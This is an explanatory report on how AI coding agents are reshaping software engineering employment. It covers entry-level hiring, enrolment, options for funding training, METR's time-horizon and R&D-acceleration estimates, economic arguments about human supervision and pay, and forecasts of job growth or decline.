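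Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) covers a survey-style report in which most firms planned to keep hiring for entry-level jobs. The number of hires could still fall sharply, since a firm that cuts its intake from 20 to five is still hiring. In India, a traditional route into software work has narrowed. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the country's top IT firms added only 17 employees net in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year. Ravindran and colleagues see this as a sharp contraction in demand for entry-level staff, though the net figure also depends on how many experienced people left.

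Graduates may be finding work at smaller firms instead. Hollingsworth and Forster's Associated Press report *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders* (2026) describes smaller businesses as taking up some of the hiring. Digital Journal's *Startups bet on AI* (2026), however, describes start-ups that use coding tools to keep their staff small.

A small firm can be a good place to learn, because a junior there may speak to customers, release code and repair it in the same week. But the firm may have nobody with time to teach. If Yu and Moon are right that formal programmes protect juniors' tasks, a move to smaller firms could leave more employed juniors with little training.

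### Computing degrees and enrolment

Fewer students are choosing computing, at least in the United States. The Computing Research Association, which represents university departments, surveyed its members in October 2025, and 62% of those who replied reported a fall in undergraduate enrolment that autumn. At the University of California, computer science enrolment fell by 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. The San Diego campus, which had added a degree in AI, was an exception, so some students may be switching to another type of computing rather than leaving the field.

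Many recent graduates are out of work, and admitting fewer students would make it easier for each one to find a first job. But students who started in 2025 will mostly graduate in 2029, and nobody knows how many junior engineers companies will want by then.

*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) argues that AI has made traditional beginners' exercises obsolete and that the structure of a course determines whether AI helps students learn. It cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two thirds of which reported that students relied on AI too much and learned superficially. Yu and Moon want universities to require courses in which AI can't meet the learning objectives for the student.

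Testing is the hardest part to change, since good code no longer proves that a student understands it. Bergh and Vassar recommend having students explain their work in assessments. The lecturer with the class of 15 has each student defend a project in a one-to-one conversation, which is very hard to fake. At 20 minutes each, that takes five hours, but it would take about 200 hours for the 598 students in the introductory course that Eastwood and colleagues studied. A large university could examine a random sample of students on each assignment, as long as everyone knew they might be chosen.

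### Sharing the cost of training

Companies train too few juniors because a rival can hire them afterwards. The table shows four ways to cover the $40,000 loss per junior from the earlier example.

| Method | Amount needed | Who pays | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship subsidy | $20,000 a year for two years | Taxpayers | Juniors, the companies that train them and later employers |
| Training levy | About 1.1% of experienced engineers' pay | Companies that train few juniors | Juniors and the companies that train many |
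| Repayment agreement | $100,000 from each engineer who leaves | Engineers who leave, or their new employers | The company that trained them |
| Lower starting pay | $20,000 a year less for two years | All juniors | The company, and juniors whose later pay makes up for it |

A subsidy is simple, but much of the money goes to companies for juniors they would have hired anyway. Suppose companies would hire 10,000 juniors without a subsidy and 12,500 with one. At $40,000 each, the government spends $500 million, or $200,000 for each additional junior. In 2020, France began paying employers up to €8,000 for an apprentice's first year, though it later reduced the amount. The number of new apprentices roughly doubled within two years, but many were in higher education and might have found jobs without the scheme.

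A levy collects money from all employers and returns it to those that train. Companies that hire engineers trained elsewhere therefore have to contribute, so a levy fits the problem better than a subsidy, although employers may pass some of the cost on to engineers through lower pay. The 1.1% figure is based on an industry with 100 experienced engineers on $150,000 a year that takes on four juniors annually. Britain has a general levy of 0.5% on pay bills above £3 million, and employers there have spent part of the money on management courses for existing staff. To prevent this, a levy for junior engineers would have to pay only for juniors, and preferably only once they had passed an independent test.

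Repayment agreements require engineers to repay some of the cost of their training if they leave early. If 40% leave, each leaver would have to repay $100,000, more than a junior's annual salary, to cover the company's loss. A smaller sum might be enough if it persuaded more people to stay, but it could also trap them with a bad employer. California has banned most such agreements in contracts signed since January 2026. They are fairer if the debt shrinks every month and disappears when the company dismisses the engineer. A rival that badly wants the engineer can pay off the remaining debt, so the company that benefits from the training helps pay for it.

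Companies could lower starting pay without any new law or administration. In the example, juniors would earn $70,000 a year instead of $90,000, and those who became experienced engineers could expect to earn the difference back. But juniors would bear the risk that agents make their skills less valuable before then, and the company could pay them less without teaching them much. Graduates with debts or without family support would find the lower pay hardest to accept. A public loan that they repaid only after their pay rose above a set level would help them, and taxpayers would bear part of the loss if the well-paid jobs never came.

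## Judging how long agents will need experienced supervisors

A junior engineer hired in 2027 will take until about 2033 to become experienced. The strongest argument against lasting engineering jobs is that by then agents may be able to supervise other agents. Agents took over much of the coding within about two years, so the fact that supervision is harder doesn't mean people will keep doing it.

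### Parts of supervision that agents already do

| Part of supervision | What agents already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | Trace how existing code works, build prototypes, help split up the work | Decide what the change must achieve |
| Answering questions | Sort other agents' requests, approve routine plans | Supply facts that nobody has written down |
| Checking the work | Write and run tests, review other agents' code | Decide what counts as proof and whether to release |
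| Answering for the result | Nothing | Take the blame and pay for the damage |

Teams of agents can already work for hours without a person, as Blahunka's overnight project showed. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

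Automated review matters most for jobs, because checking takes so much of a supervisor's time. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of serious faults. Adding a second reviewer whose mistakes were unrelated would cut that to 4%, but if every added reviewer missed the same faults as the first, 20% would remain however many were added. Catalini and colleagues expect AI reviewers to share blind spots. A company can measure how many they share by planting faults. If AI reviewers found as many as experienced engineers did, the company would have little reason to pay engineers to look for faults.

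### Long tasks and weak judgement

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks an agent can do, where length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent runs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time.

This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year.

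The exact lengths are uncertain. METR's January 2026 version of the test had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimates for the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes, so this is a reason to discount the early gains more than the recent ones.

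An agent with a long horizon may also still be unable to do an engineer's job. METR compares agents with people who are new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, rather than with an engineer who knows, for example, that a clinic's billing system runs at midnight. Its standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, but agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. If an agent succeeds only half the time, someone also still has to check which results are correct.

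The November update tested judgement more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Engineers do similar work when they decide what would prove that a change works. Models are probably weak at this partly because developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier when a computer can check the answers.

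Agents also do less well on real work than benchmarks suggest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 46% of the research tasks that OpenAI's staff delegated to them and that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such company data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon for the same models inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Some of the gap may come from staff giving agents impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,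 2026).

But human time per task can fall quickly even while people stay in charge. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart.

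### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, on well-specified tasks, as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up.

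Suppose agents would need another eight years at the old pace before they could supervise themselves. They would need a little over six years at 1.3 times that pace, four years at double the pace, and less than three years at triple the pace. A junior who takes six years to train might therefore become experienced shortly before agents stop needing supervisors, or more than three years afterward.

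Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic made METR leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. The estimated speed-up also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it's unclear whether judgement is improving as fast. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might.

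Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the estimate implies for people. In a simple model, researchers' labour and the computing they use for experiments matter equally:

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed of discovery takes four times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks the effect on Anthropic's researchers is now closer to tenfold, because the easy discoveries are made first. If that is right, a company can speed up its staff enormously and still want more of them, as Anthropic's tripling in size within a year suggests. But few companies have as much use for extra research as an AI developer does.

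### The O-ring argument

Automating most of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. Economists call this the O-ring argument, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Michael Kremer's 1993 theory, one bad step can ruin the value of all the others:

expected value = value if everything works × chance that step 1 is right × chance that step 2 is right × …

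Suppose a software change has four steps and is worth $1,000 if all are done correctly and nothing otherwise. Agents do three of them. An engineer does the fourth, deciding what the customer needs, and gets it right 95% of the time.

| Agents' success on each of the first three steps | Agents' success on the fourth step | What using an engineer for the fourth step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | $86 |
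| 90% | 70% | $182 |
| 99% | 70% | $243 |
| 99% | 93% | $19 |
| 99% | 95% | $0 |

As agents improve, the value of the engineer's judgement nearly triples, but one more improvement then removes almost all of it. Engineers' work could therefore be most valuable shortly before agents learn the last step, so high pay is a poor sign that a job is safe.

The evidence so far fits the upper rows, since agents do well on work that a computer can check and poorly on judgement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of the argument in May 2026, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why*). Each person then gets through ten times as much work. If AI later does 95%, each gets through 20 times as much, so buyers would have to double their orders again to keep everybody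 employed.

The remaining human work also limits how many jobs agents can remove. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses a strict version of this limit, in which faster coding can't make up for slow work elsewhere. If an engineer spends half their time on work other than coding, even instant coding can only double their output. Half of the jobs would then remain even if demand for software didn't grow, but only until agents speed up the rest of the work.

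### Comparative advantage

Even if agents were better than people at every step, people could still have work as long as computing power was scarce. David Ricardo made the same point about countries in 1817, arguing that a country that is better at making everything still gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest from others.

Suppose an hour on a set of chips can either check ten software changes or produce $500 worth of drug research. An engineer can check two changes an hour. Using the chips for one check means giving up $50 of research, so their owner would rather pay an engineer up to $50 a check, or $100 an hour. Now suppose companies build so many more chips that an extra hour on a set produces only $100 worth of research. Using the chips for one check then means giving up only $10 of research, so the engineer can earn at most $20 an hour for the same work.

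Comparative advantage therefore gives people a reason to expect work, but it doesn't show that their wages will stay at their present level. Wages could even rise if new uses made computing more valuable faster than companies could build chips. The argument applies to work in general, not specifically to software engineering, so an engineer's comparative advantage may be in nursing or in repairing data-centre cooling systems.

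### Roles that law or customers keep for people

In a model by Banerjee and colleagues, a task that has gone entirely to AI never needs to return to people if AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises, people's stays the same, and switching costs nothing. A rule requiring a minimum share of human work can prevent this permanent shift.

Lawmakers could write such a rule for software that runs hospitals or power stations, though liability rules like the EU's don't require it. The rule would be more likely to preserve the role of approver than the number of jobs, since one person spending five minutes on each release could approve 96 in an eight-hour day. Pay for this work would hold up best if only licensed engineers could do it. If any employee could sign, companies would give the task to the lowest-paid one, and approval would soon provide little assurance.

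Customers' preference for human workers probably protects engineers' jobs less than nurses' or teachers', because patients who get a text from a clinic don't know or care who wrote the program that sent it. But a bank may want a named engineer to call when payments stop at night, and may be willing to pay for one even if an agent usually fixes the fault first.

### The ceiling on pay

If an agent can do the whole job, including the supervision, then

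highest pay = price of the computing that replaces the person + extra that the buyer will pay to have a person

If an AI agent can do a day's work with $200 of computing, a buyer with no other reason to prefer a person will pay a person at most about $200 for it, or $25 an hour. The engineer in the earlier cost comparison costs $960 a day. One attempt at that engineer's task used $40 of tokens, so $200 would cover five attempts. If the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling at least fivefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the $200 ceiling will drop to at most $40 after one year and $8 after two.

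Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen to any work that a machine can measure, however much training it takes. Pay could stay above the ceiling for a while, because companies need time to switch to agents. A switching cost of $10,000, spread over the 250 working days of the first year, would add $40 a day to what an engineer can charge. The ceiling depends on the provider's price, not the cost of running the chips. A provider with no serious competitor could charge $800 for the day's work, and engineers could then earn almost that much.

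The cost of computing caps an engineer's pay only if an agent can do the whole job. If the agent still needs an hour and a half of supervision a day at $120 an hour, replacing the engineer costs $380 a day instead of $200. More importantly, the cost of computing doesn't cap the supervisor's pay, because no amount of computing can replace the supervisor yet. Agents still can't do all of a software engineer's job. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said in July 2026 that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any job in the US Labor Department's list of occupations.

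### Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for software developers and testers would grow by 15% between 2024 and 2034, compared with about 3% for all jobs. Its earlier projections were higher, at 25% for 2022 to 2032 and 17% for 2023 to 2033. The Bureau has also underestimated growth before. It expected 17% more developers between 2014 and 2024, and the number rose from about 1.1 million to about 1.7 million, although changes in how it classifies jobs may explain part of the difference. Its projections rely heavily on past trends, so they would be a weak guide if agents' abilities changed suddenly.

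Experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. It gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, although the two questions describe almost the same thing. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date for outperforming people at 2060. Both surveys predate coding agents, and neither covered who would supervise software.

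AI company leaders and people who follow them closely expect much faster change. The table includes forecasts reported by Lichtenberg and in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Much too early for the industry as a whole |
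| May 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, with almost four years left |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | An automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Before November 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | AI progress speeds up by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR estimates about twice at Anthropic |
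| July 2026 | Peter McCrory | AI doesn't noticeably raise US unemployment within a year | Open until July 2027 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Open |
| November 2026 | Benjamin Todd, writer on AI | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year | Open |

In these few cases, AI met or exceeded forecasts of its measurable abilities, while the forecast about code across the whole industry set too early a date. A longer record might look different. The forecasters also have a financial interest, since investors may value an AI company more if they expect its products to replace workers. Amodei's view has moved back and forth. After his milder remarks in May 2026, he said in June that lasting job losses might be built into the technology.

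People sometimes disagree about a forecast's accuracy because they measure different things. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, described AI speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz considers the measured speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100. Naam's comparison is more relevant to how long companies will need supervisors, because it concerns messy work inside a company.

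### Conditions for growth, slow decline and fast decline

The table gives illustrative numbers for the next five years. The jobs left equal the remaining share of human time multiplied by the growth in orders, excluding any new tasks.

| | Jobs grow | Jobs shrink slowly | Jobs shrink fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per piece of software | Down 50% | Down 70% | Down 95% |
| Orders | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
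| Jobs left of 100 | 125 | 75 | 20 |
| Change per year | +5% | −6% | −28% |

The number of jobs grows if agents' judgement improves slowly and buyers find many new uses for cheaper software. The time experienced engineers spend on each accepted change would fall at first, then level off. Companies would run short of people who can judge the agents' work, so pay would rise for new hires as well as existing staff, and employers would start advertising for juniors again. Indeed's index of software job advertisements, at about 72.5 in October 2026, would climb back towards its pre-pandemic level of 100.

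Total employment would probably fall slowly if agents learn to check ordinary software while people keep the work where faults are expensive. If about 4% of experienced engineers leave each year, companies could make most of a 6% cut by not replacing them, so unemployment among experienced engineers would rise only a little. The junior share of hires would stay low. Vendors would guarantee their agents' work on internal tools but cap or refuse cover for payment systems.

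The number of jobs falls fast if agents can do the whole job, including the judgement, for most software. No company can cut 28% of its engineers a year without layoffs, and experienced people would lose their jobs too. Earlier signs would include AI reviewers finding as many planted faults as experienced engineers do, and companies releasing important software without human review. It would be especially strong evidence if insurers charged those companies no more than others, because insurers lose money when they misjudge risk. Prices for software work would also fall towards the cost of tokens.

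Human time per accepted change should move before employment does, and any company can measure it. The fast decline requires it to fall by about 45% a year for five years. METR's pilot found a fall of that size between two models released four months apart, but only on one task, where a computer could measure the result. Repeating the comparison on work where the customer's needs are unclear would give much better evidence of how long agents will need experienced supervisors.
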